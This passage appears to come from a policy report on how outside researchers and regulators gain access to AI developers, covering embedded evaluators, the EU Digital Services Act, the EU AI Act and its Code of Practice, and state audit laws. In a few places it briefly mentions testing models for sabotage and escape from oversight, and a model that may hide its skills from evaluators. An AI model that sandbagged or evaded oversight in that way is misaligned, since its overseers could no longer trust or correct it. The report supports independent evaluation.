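This removes the financial tie to the developer but limits METR's growth to what donors will fund. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field where many of the people who care about AI safety have worked for a developer, invested in one or befriended someone who works at one. They are also a weaker incentive to favor a developer than a contract that the developer can decline to renew.

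OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values being independently owned, but the company still has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might one day make another offer.

Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Developers could pay into a pooled fund, and an independent board could choose the evaluators. A developer that disliked a report could not then punish the evaluator by ending its contract. The board would need a secure income, or a large contributor could threaten to leave.

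The amounts needn't be large. Suppose an evaluator costs $300,000 a year, including overheads. (The figure is invented.) Apollo's team of six would cost $600,000 for four months. A permanent team of six at each of five developers would cost

5 × 6 × $300,000 = $9 million a year,

not counting compute. That is nearly the whole budget of the American testing centre, but very little for companies that spend billions on chips. If developers can't agree on who should pay how much, a government could charge each of them a fee, as regulators in other industries do.

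### Other developers

Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be the only developers that have announced agreements for embedded evaluators. Others give outside testers more limited access, without a standing presence inside the company. Google, Meta and xAI have all given METR access, for example. In May, Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark for sabotage and attempts to escape oversight, according to Apollo's *Scheming research*.

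Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed Amodei's essay, which included the proposal for embedded evaluators. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed such evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that each company is responsible for the safety of its own products and shouldn't release one it isn't confident in.

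Huang's rule doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face that led to the first visits to OpenAI, because the agents responsible were running inside OpenAI and not in a released product. After the attack, METR called on developers to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work, The Decoder reports. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also accepted the principle of an outside auditor by signing the White House accord. If one of them never appoints an auditor, or shows its auditor very little, the accord gives nobody the power to object in court.

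## Compulsory data access for researchers under the EU Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, requires some companies to open internal data to researchers they did not choose. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Lawmakers wrote it mainly with social networks and online shops in mind. It now matters for AI too, because many platforms have built-in chatbots and the European Commission, the EU's executive, brought ChatGPT under the same rules in August 2026.

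### Why voluntary sharing failed

Before the DSA, people who studied social media depended on whatever the platforms chose to share. In 2018 academics set up Social Science One, a partnership with Facebook that was supposed to give outside researchers data on the links people shared. Facebook took almost two years to release the main dataset. In 2021 it admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings weren't clear. By then, some researchers had spent months or years working with the data.

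Other schemes worked well until the platform ended them. Meta's CrowdTangle tool showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. X withdrew its free research API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X still sold access, but its packages for large customers reportedly started at $42,000 a month. That is $504,000 a year, about five times the largest typical Foresight Institute grant.

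The AI boom gave platforms another reason to restrict access. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) notes that they wanted to stop rival AI companies from training on their data without permission. The restrictions also affected researchers who had no intention of training a model.

### Who can apply, and for what

Article 40 lets "vetted researchers" request data that the public can't see. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces the conditions. An applicant must:

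- belong to a research organisation, which means a university, institute or similar body that does research on a non-profit or public-interest basis
- be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the project
- show that she can keep the data secure and protect personal information
- show that she needs the data she asks for, over the period she asks for
- promise to publish the results free of charge

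Researchers need separate approval for each project. They don't need to live in the EU, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, recorded in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). A nonprofit such as METR could perhaps qualify if it showed that research was its main purpose. An academic with a grant from OpenAI would have to declare it, and the regulator would decide whether she was still independent.

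The project must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, or assess what a platform does to reduce them. The DSA's list of these risks is broad, covering illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children, and physical and mental well-being. A study of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm fits easily. An interpretability researcher studying how a network represents deception would struggle to connect her question to a harm that the service might cause in the EU.

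### From application to data

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that enforces much of the DSA. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on applications. That is usually Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in 2025, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025). A researcher can apply through her own country's coordinator, which makes an initial assessment, but the Irish regulator still makes the final decision for those services.

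The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which came into force on October 29, 2025, sets out the detailed procedure. The coordinator has 80 working days to refuse, with reasons, or send the platform a "reasoned request", which specifies what data to provide, how, and by what date. The coordinator can take longer if it justifies the delay.

The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that providing it would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator rules on the platform's request within 15 days. Commercial considerations don't automatically justify a refusal, though they can justify stricter conditions on access.

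A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation. The coordinator doesn't have to take part, and its decision stands if the mediation fails. The table shows how long a dispute could take if everyone used all the time available, excluding public holidays and extensions.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Weeks since application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the application | Coordinator | 80 working days | 16 |
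| Ask for changes | Platform | 15 days | 18 |
| Rule on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days | 20 |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days | 21 |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days | 25 |
| Mediate | Coordinator and platform | Up to 40 working days | 33 |

So a researcher could wait about four months if the platform raises no objection and nearly eight if it contests everything, plus the time the request allows for delivering the data. A court case could take much longer. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide to the Irish process, says a platform that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may need to challenge the request through an appeal in Ireland.

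The coordinator also chooses the form of access. The platform might send the data to the researcher, or let her analyse it in a secure computing environment that prevents her from copying it out. Whoever runs that environment must log who uses it and provide enough computing power for the project. The platform must explain its data with codebooks and records of changes. It can't ban standard analysis software or require researchers to delete data by a certain date unless the reasoned request includes these restrictions.

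Article 40 puts researchers in a much stronger position than the embedded assessors at OpenAI. OpenAI approves the members of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant the team's requests for more access, while under Article 40 a regulator makes both kinds of decision.

### Data that anyone can see

Researchers have a separate right to data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and their like counts. This right is useful because nobody can copy millions of posts by hand, and platforms often forbid scraping (automated collection). Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that applicants go directly to the platform. They don't have to belong to a research organisation, but they must still meet the conditions on independence, funding, security and need. The platform must provide access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

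The value of this right for studying chatbots depends on where people use them. Grok, the chatbot on X, answers many users in public threads, so a researcher could collect thousands of its replies. Most ChatGPT conversations are private, so there is much less public material to collect. Platforms also disagree about which data counts as public, and Weller said their application procedures differed widely.

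### Who pays

Article 40 and the delegated regulation do not explicitly require access to be free, but they give platforms no right to charge for data. A platform that demanded payment would be adding a condition to a legal duty without any clear basis. Other EU laws do allow charges. Under the new European rules on health data, holders can bill researchers for the work of making data available, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*. The EU Data Act also permits payment in some cases.

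The platform therefore has to pay to extract the data, document it and build an interface. It must also publish a catalogue of its internal data, staff a contact point and pay for any mediation it requests. The researcher pays for her own time, the security measures she promised and the analysis. The regulation requires the secure environment to have enough computing power, but doesn't say who should fund it when a third party runs it.

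Preparing an application can itself be expensive. Weller's list of requirements includes data management plans, a formal privacy risk assessment and compliance with international security standards. A three-person nonprofit may not have the lawyers and data protection staff who can help with these at a large university.

### How far the law reaches AI

Recommender systems, which choose what each user sees, are the clearest case. The delegated regulation gives examples of data that researchers can request, including what individual users saw and how they reacted, and the information a platform uses to personalise recommendations. The examples also include the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives different groups of users different versions of a feature. Regulators can also demand an explanation of how an algorithm works, but Article 40 doesn't give researchers that power.

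The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT was the first chatbot to receive such a designation. OpenAI had counted about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

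ChatGPT's designation as a search engine leaves some doubt about whether researchers can get conversations in which it doesn't search the web. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging. However, OpenAI must also assess risks from systems "related" to its search service, and they think the chat function could count as one. If it doesn't, a researcher might get conversations about the news but not those in which people talk about suicide. Including the chat function seems more sensible, since a user can move from one kind of question to the other without leaving the page.

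A/B test results may be the most valuable data that safety researchers could request. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, and later acknowledged that people in its small A/B tests had seemed to like it. Outside researchers could use such results to study whether a company's usual measures of success reward flattery.

Article 40 is much less likely to give researchers a model's weights, activations or checkpoints. The regulation's list of examples includes nothing like them. The list isn't exhaustive, so a researcher could still request them, but OpenAI would object that the request endangered its security and trade secrets, and the coordinator would probably agree. Article 40 also doesn't seem to cover models that a company uses only internally, except where tests of those models concern a feature of the public service.

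The threshold depends on the number of users, not on how capable a model is. A company with few European users could build a highly dangerous model and have no obligation to give researchers data under Article 40. A separate law, the EU's AI Act, gives regulators powers over the developers of such models.

### A request about a chatbot

Suppose a psychologist at a Belgian university suspects that a social network's built-in chatbot keeps teenagers talking about self-harm instead of directing them to help. The network is a designated platform with its EU base in Dublin. She could test the chatbot by posing as a teenager, but that wouldn't show what real teenagers ask or whether they come back the next night.

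The psychologist starts with the platform's data catalogue and its latest risk assessment. Companies have begun to mention this kind of harm in their assessments. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Google added people's use of AI to think about suicide and self-harm, and unhealthy relationships with chatbots. If the platform she is studying has done the same, its catalogue should describe the relevant data. She can still ask for data the catalogue leaves out.

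In her application, she asks for 50,000 conversations from a six-month period, with names removed, in which the platform's filter detected a mention of self-harm by EU users aged 13 to 17. She also asks for the dates on which the company changed the chatbot's safety rules and the results of any A/B tests of its replies, and explains why public data would not be enough. Conversations about self-harm reveal information about health, which European privacy law protects especially strictly, so she also has to identify a legal basis for using them and assess the risks to the users.

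If a researcher applies on January 4, 2027, the Irish regulator has until about the end of April to decide. It might first ask whether she needs all 50,000 conversations she requested, and she might settle for 10,000.

Any argument by the platform that its chatbot is a separate product outside the DSA looks weak, because the Commission apparently treats a built-in chatbot as part of the platform. The evidence is an inquiry into X that the EU opened in January 2026 because Grok had generated sexualised fake images of women and minors, according to Respekt's *Síť X se odvolala proti unijní pokutě ve výši 120 milionů eur* (2026).

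A better objection is that the conversations are intimate and that revealing the filter's exact settings would help people evade it. The platform must offer an alternative when it raises this objection, so it proposes to run the psychologist's software on its own servers and send her only totals, such as how often the chatbot mentioned a helpline.

She could not learn from totals whether the chatbot gave the helpline number immediately or after 20 messages of encouragement. The coordinator could therefore order the platform to provide the conversations in a secure environment, with identifying details removed, but let it keep the filter settings secret. If the platform didn't ask for mediation, she would have this ruling by about the end of May. The compromise seems fair, though no coordinator is known to have ruled on a comparable case.

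### Privacy, secrecy and unreliable data

Privacy is the hardest of the platforms' objections to answer. While the Commission was drafting the rules, platforms argued that their data was too sensitive for researchers, who might handle it carelessly. Weller noted that the same companies regularly sell data. That is a good reply when researchers request the kind of data the companies sell, but not when they request a teenager's private conversation with a chatbot.

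The delegated regulation treats the platform's duty to provide data as a legal basis for sharing personal information, so nobody has to ask users for permission. Their protection comes from the Digital Services Coordinator's review, the secure environment and the researcher's duty to protect their data. The coordinator can also end a project's access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions. These are serious safeguards, but a researcher could still recognise someone from the details of a conversation.

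Strict security also makes research slower. At a conference in Paris in November 2026, Commission official Victor Alamercery acknowledged a tension between keeping data secure and keeping it usable, Alliancy reports. For example, a psychologist who can use only the software provided in a secure environment may not be able to run the language model she needs to classify 10,000 conversations.

Article 40 deals with trade secrets by making the platform explain precisely what it wants to protect and suggest another way to meet the request. This works well if the coordinator understands the technology, but one with little experience of AI may find it hard to tell whether a log of safety changes would help a competitor. The coordinator can consult independent experts, who must have no financial or personal ties to either side. It must also publish a summary of each reasoned request, which should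 help later applicants see what it considers acceptable.

The rules do less to ensure that the data is accurate, and it still comes from the company under study. Facebook left about half of its American users out of the Social Science One data, and nobody outside the company noticed for more than a year. Alamercery suggested checking internal data against other sources, such as advertising archives, transparency reports and court documents. Those sources contain little about private conversations with chatbots. Researchers could instead ask volunteers to donate their chat histories and see whether the platform's data shows similar patterns, although volunteers may not be typical users.

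### What researchers have received so far

By May 19, 2026, nearly seven months after the procedure opened, the national coordinators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them. Most sought data from social media platforms, and AI features were among the main topics, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Matheson wrote around the same time that the Irish regulator had not yet sent any platform a reasoned request, and mentioned a report that the regulator had rejected one application.

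It is unclear whether anyone had received data by September. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on September 4 that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, was already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above search results) take readers away from news sites. On September 16 Weller said that coordinators had not approved any applications. Her statement comes from Bruns' notes and could be slightly out of date, but it fits the Irish regulator's record better than Vermeulen and Lemoine's account does. AlgorithmWatch may have applied and still been waiting for an answer.

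If Weller was right, the coordinators had probably missed many of their deadlines. Eighty working days from May 19 ended around September 10, so all 49 applicants should have had an answer by the time she spoke, unless the coordinators had extended the deadline or considered the applications incomplete. Weller said coordinators examined applications very closely and asked several rounds of questions before considering approval. Some delay is normal under a new law, and a leak after a careless early approval would do a lot of damage, but a year's wait is hard for a doctoral student with three years of funding.

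Researchers also have trouble knowing what data to ask for. Weller called the data catalogues underdeveloped and superficial, and pointed out that a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each. One refusal could therefore still prevent a comparison of four chatbots, though it would come from a regulator instead of a company. The Irish regulator would often decide all four applications, so they would be more likely to succeed or fail together than requests to four companies.

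### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission has more of an enforcement record on public data. On December 5, 2025, it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Two of the three breaches concerned X's paid "blue checkmark", which misled users about which accounts were genuine, and its archive of advertisements. The third was restricting researchers' access to public data. Pingen (2025) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X's terms banned researchers from collecting this data independently, for example by scraping. X's own procedure for giving them access was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

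X had 90 working days, until about mid-April 2026, to fix the problems with researchers' access. In February it appealed to the EU's General Court, claiming that the investigation was incomplete and superficial and that the Commission had violated X's right to defend itself. BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026) reports that the United States asked in September to join the case on X's side. The fine came two years after the investigation began in December 2023, and the appeal was still pending nearly a year after the fine.

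In October 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made requesting public data so burdensome that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data. Companies can reply to such findings before the Commission makes a final decision. When the Commission summarised its enforcement on public data in May 2026, it mentioned several open proceedings, commitments it had accepted from the shopping site AliExpress, and the fine on X. The Meta and TikTok cases were presumably still unresolved then.

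The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or $1.2 billion for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. Ignoring a reasoned request could therefore cost far more than preparing the data, but a company that expects years of investigation and appeals may still prefer to wait.

Researchers can also sue for access themselves. In February 2025 a Berlin court issued an interim order requiring X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International access to public data about the German federal election. X contested the order. National courts can act much faster than the Commission, which matters when the data concerns an election a few weeks away. But an interim order about one election doesn't settle what researchers can demand in general.

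A platform can also avoid its duty to researchers under Article 40 by successfully challenging its designation. The adult site Stripchat told the Commission that it had about 31 million monthly users in the EU, after subtracting 49% of its visitors because they had looked at only one page. The Commission rejected that subtraction and counted about 62 million. In October 2026 the General Court found that the Commission was entitled to do so, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). The ruling makes it harder for a chatbot company to stay below the 45 million threshold by excluding people who ask only one question.

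## Laws that oblige developers to admit examiners: the EU AI Act and Illinois

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission examine a general-purpose AI model without its developer's consent. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. The Act gives much deeper access to the model itself than the Digital Services Act does, but it gives that access to the regulator. Researchers outside government benefit mainly through a voluntary code of practice, or if the Commission appoints them as experts.

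### What the Commission can demand

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026. Every such developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, however few users it has in Europe. Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer from these extra duties. Models already on the market before August 2025 get a transitional period.

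Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for its documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Commission and can ask it to send such a request (SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024).

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, evaluate a model itself. The office can do this either to check whether a developer is complying, if the documents don't settle this, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

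Suppose a developer states in its documents that its model won't help anyone make a pathogen more dangerous, but its test reports cover only questions in English. The AI Office could ask for further tests. If the developer's answers didn't satisfy the office, it could demand a version of the model without refusal training and have biologists question that version in other languages.

If the biologists found a serious problem, the Commission could use Article 93. The European Commission explains that this article lets it require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined simply for refusing access for an evaluation, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

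The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, half the maximum under the Digital Services Act. For a start-up with €100 million, the maximum is 15% of a year's revenue. A large developer would probably lose less by paying the fine than by losing its European customers, so the power to remove a model from the market is the stronger threat.

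### How an evaluation would work

The European Commission adopted detailed procedures in July 2026, and they entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and tools to inspect and change its state while it runs. It can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". This would be AL3 access to the model in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, and it goes well beyond what OpenAI has agreed to give Transluce or Apollo.

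The procedures also address some ways a developer could grant access but still obstruct the evaluation. The Commission can set a deadline and a minimum connection speed, so a developer can't supply a model that responds very slowly. It can also require the developer to switch off logging where the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation requires it. Otherwise the developer could read the examiners' questions, work out what they suspect and fix only that.

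The Commission usually finds experts through an open call, and can build a standing list from the applicants. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or get help through ordinary procurement. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

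Accenture, which sells services built on Claude, would have trouble passing that test for an evaluation of Anthropic. But the rule could also count against specialist groups such as Apollo, which has an agreement with OpenAI. The people who know most about testing frontier models often learned how to do it under contract to the companies that make them. The regulation requires the Commission to weigh such contracts but doesn't automatically disqualify evaluators who have them, which seems right while the field is so small.

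A developer can't veto an expert's appointment, but it can object that the expert lacks the required independence or skills. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the developer clearly proves this.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, without waiting for a full investigation. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the developer must appear at first sight to have broken the Act.

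It is less clear whether the Commission could demand access to a model that a company uses only internally. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it should hear about many of them early. But the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and a developer could argue that its newest model isn't on the market yet.

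### The first requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. One set was about safety. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release.

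The other set concerned copyright and training data, and went to companies that had not published the required summary or had not answered informal questions. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later said about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 had received the copyright ones. Earlier reports put the copyright requests alone at more than 30, which may be the total for both sets.

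Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among those asked for information, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). No Chinese developer has announced a testing agreement with the American government, so the EU's law has reached companies that the voluntary system has not. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, and in October the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

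A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still doesn't answer, Euractiv reports. The AI Office prefers to start with informal discussions about compliance. It doesn't appear to have begun a formal evaluation under Article 92, so the powers to demand weights and source code are untested. A developer might challenge the first such demand in court, as X did with its fine under the Digital Services Act.

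The AI Office has been preparing to do more. It has added 38 staff, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. OpenAI employees can use it to report problems without going through the company, which isn't always possible when they report to Apollo's assessors.

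For some products, the office can also inspect a company's premises or interview people there. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, these powers cover AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT appears to qualify, since OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model.

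### What the Code of Practice promises outside evaluators

The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but gives little detail on how to do so. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, supplies that detail for companies that choose to sign it. Its safety and security chapter provides for outside evaluators before and after a model's release.

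Before release, signatories must have independent evaluators assess the model for systemic risk, unless the developer has already shown the model to be as safe as a comparable one or can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security rules. The developer gives them adequate access, which can include activations, gradients, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

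Developers and evaluators could easily disagree about what is "adequate." A developer might decide that queries and chains of thought are adequate for a test of hacking ability, while an evaluator who suspects that the model is hiding its skills wants to see its activations. The exception for failed searches could also become a loophole if a company offers terms that no good evaluator would accept.

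The provisions that apply after release matter more to academics, because a researcher can apply without waiting for the company to commission a test. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators also get both versions' chains of thought, where these exist. The company must publish its criteria for judging applications, and can set stricter criteria for more sensitive kinds of access.

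On paper, this is much better than the credits Anthropic and OpenAI give researchers. A psychologist could read a chatbot's reasoning directly to see whether it shows that the chatbot has noticed a user's distress. She could also compare the two versions to find out whether a cautious reply came from the model or its safeguards.

Signatories also promise not to sue evaluators or cut off their access because of their tests or what they publish. This resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it protects only evaluators whom the company has accepted. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data or endanger the public, and they must follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms are far more generous than those in OpenAI's contracts with testers of unreleased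 models.

The company still picks the evaluators, which weakens the requirement. Published criteria make an unfair refusal easier to spot, but a company that accepts five evaluators and turns away 50 may still claim that five is a suitable number. A rejected researcher could complain to the AI Office, but the Code gives her no right to be admitted.

### Who signed

Arab 48 reports that the Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the promises to evaluators. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign at all, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025).

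A company that refuses to sign the Code still has to obey the Act, and the Commission can demand access to its models. The company has to show in some other way that it complies, and the Commission has warned non-signatories to expect closer scrutiny. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories face less paperwork and more legal certainty because regulators will treat following the Code as evidence of compliance.

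Meta's refusal affects outside researchers more than it affects the Commission. A researcher can hold OpenAI to its published promise of free access, but Meta has made no such promise. Meta might satisfy the Act by hiring its own evaluators or by a method that involves no academics.

### The public summary of training data

The summary of training data is the one thing the Act requires developers to give everybody. The Commission presented a template for it in July 2025 as a common minimum, Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes template for suppliers of general AI models* reports. A completed summary lists the main collections of data that went into a model and describes the other sources, according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*. (The IDPC is Malta's data protection regulator.)

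A list of collections is useful to a newspaper that suspects a developer of copying its articles, but safety researchers usually need to know which documents the model was trained on, how often, and at what stage. To interpret the shutdown test that John Steidley described, for example, they would need to know whether the training data contained thousands of stories about machines that calmly accept being switched off. A summary might reveal only that the data included text written by other AI models.

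A summary also does not let researchers repeat part of a model's training, as they can with the OLMo models. They would need the training text, the order in which it was used and the checkpoints.

The summary can still help a researcher find out whether a model was trained on the test questions she plans to use. If it names a large public dataset, she can download the dataset and search it for the questions. If she finds them, she should probably write new ones, since the model may have memorised the answers. Even if she doesn't, the model may still have seen them in another source.

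Even this limited benefit depends on developers filling in the template properly. Euractiv reports that by August 2026 many had supplied only sketchy information or none. The Commission can ask for more under Article 91, but it has to protect business secrets in the replies, so researchers may never see the most useful details.

### Annual audits in Illinois and a register in California

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, whether or not a regulator is suspicious or has staff to spare. The European Commission, by contrast, decides case by case whether to evaluate a model, and so far it has preferred to talk with developers instead.

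How much an audit reveals depends on who hires the auditor. Companies normally choose and pay their own financial auditors. If AI developers do the same, their auditors will have a conflict of interest like Accenture's at Anthropic. Limiting how many years a company can keep the same auditor would help.

The scope of the audit matters just as much. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own safety policy needs test reports, records of decisions and interviews with staff, but may never need to use the model. If the policy is weak, a company could pass every year while selling a dangerous product. The biologists in the earlier example would test the model directly and could find a danger that the company's policy never mentioned.

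California's AB 1405 provides for a state register of auditors, which can make it easier to check an auditor's background and to complain about bad work. It doesn't require developers to admit auditors, so it is most useful alongside a law such as Illinois's that creates demand for audits.

### What an academic gains

Researchers pursuing their own questions gain much less from these laws than regulators and hired auditors do. The table compares the European routes to access, including the one under the Digital Services Act.

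| Route | Who chooses the examiner | What the developer must open | Who chooses the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation under Article 92 | The Commission | Whatever the evaluation needs, up to weights and source code | The Commission |
| Outside evaluation before release, under the Code | The developer | Adequate access, which can include activations and gradients | Mainly the developer, within the systemic risks |
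| Free access after release, under the Code | The developer, by published criteria | The released version, the least safeguarded version and their chains of thought | The evaluator, within the systemic risks |
| Vetted access under the Digital Services Act | A national regulator | Data about the service and its users | The researcher, within the systemic risks |

None of these routes gives an academic access to a model's internals for a question she chose herself. For example, an interpretability researcher might think she has found a pattern of activations that appears when a model lies. After testing it on open models, she would want to know whether it also exists in GPT-6 Astra. Free access under the Code would let her provoke lies and read the chain of thought, but not see the activations. OpenAI could invite her to evaluate a model before release, but it has no duty to invite her in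 particular.

She could also answer the Commission's call for experts. If chosen, she might see everything she wanted, but only if the Commission happened to be investigating deception in that model. Experts must keep sensitive information confidential, so she might not be able to publish her results. Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act, by comparison, must promise to publish theirs.

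There is good reason to be stricter about weights than about a platform's records, because a stolen model can't be recovered and a university laboratory is easier to break into than OpenAI's servers. But as NDIF shows, the researcher can have her test run on the weights without holding a copy, and running it could take an afternoon. The Commission could let outside researchers submit tests like hers for its experts to run during an evaluation, then publish totals that reveal no trade secrets. She wouldn't need an account, and the experts would get tests they might not have thought of.

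The AI Office is still working out what it expects of evaluators hired by developers. In July 2026, it and specialists from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Scores would make it harder for a developer to present a friendly consultancy as an independent examiner. They could also exclude a small university group that has good ideas but no record of testing frontier models, particularly if its earlier work is confidential.

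In January 2027 the AI Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what these evaluators should be able to see, including models that companies use only internally, how to resolve disputes over access, and when a developer may redact or delay a report. At OpenAI, the company and its board committee currently decide most of these questions. If the AI Office decides that good practice requires more, it could press developers to offer better terms, and a developer that declined would be refusing a regulator that can demand access itself.

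## Compelling a holder to provide: what US and EU law requires in payment

In 1972 the US Congress required pesticide companies to let competitors rely on their safety data in return for payment. If the two sides can't agree on a price, a third party sets it. This is a liability rule for research data, and it is more favorable to the holder than the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives platforms no right to charge researchers.

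### Relying on a competitor's pesticide tests

Nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it, and the applicant must show that the pesticide won't cause unreasonable harm to the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the test data it submitted, according to the Supreme Court's 1984 opinion in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*.

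A second company that wants to sell the same chemical can repeat the tests or ask the EPA to take the first company's results into account. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) sets the terms, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*:

- For ten years after the EPA registers a new active ingredient, a competitor needs the first company's written permission to rely on the original data. The EPA can extend this by up to three years if the company adds minor uses of the pesticide.
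- Outside that period, and until 15 years after the company submitted the data, a competitor can rely on it without permission but must offer to pay.
- After that, anyone can rely on it free of charge.

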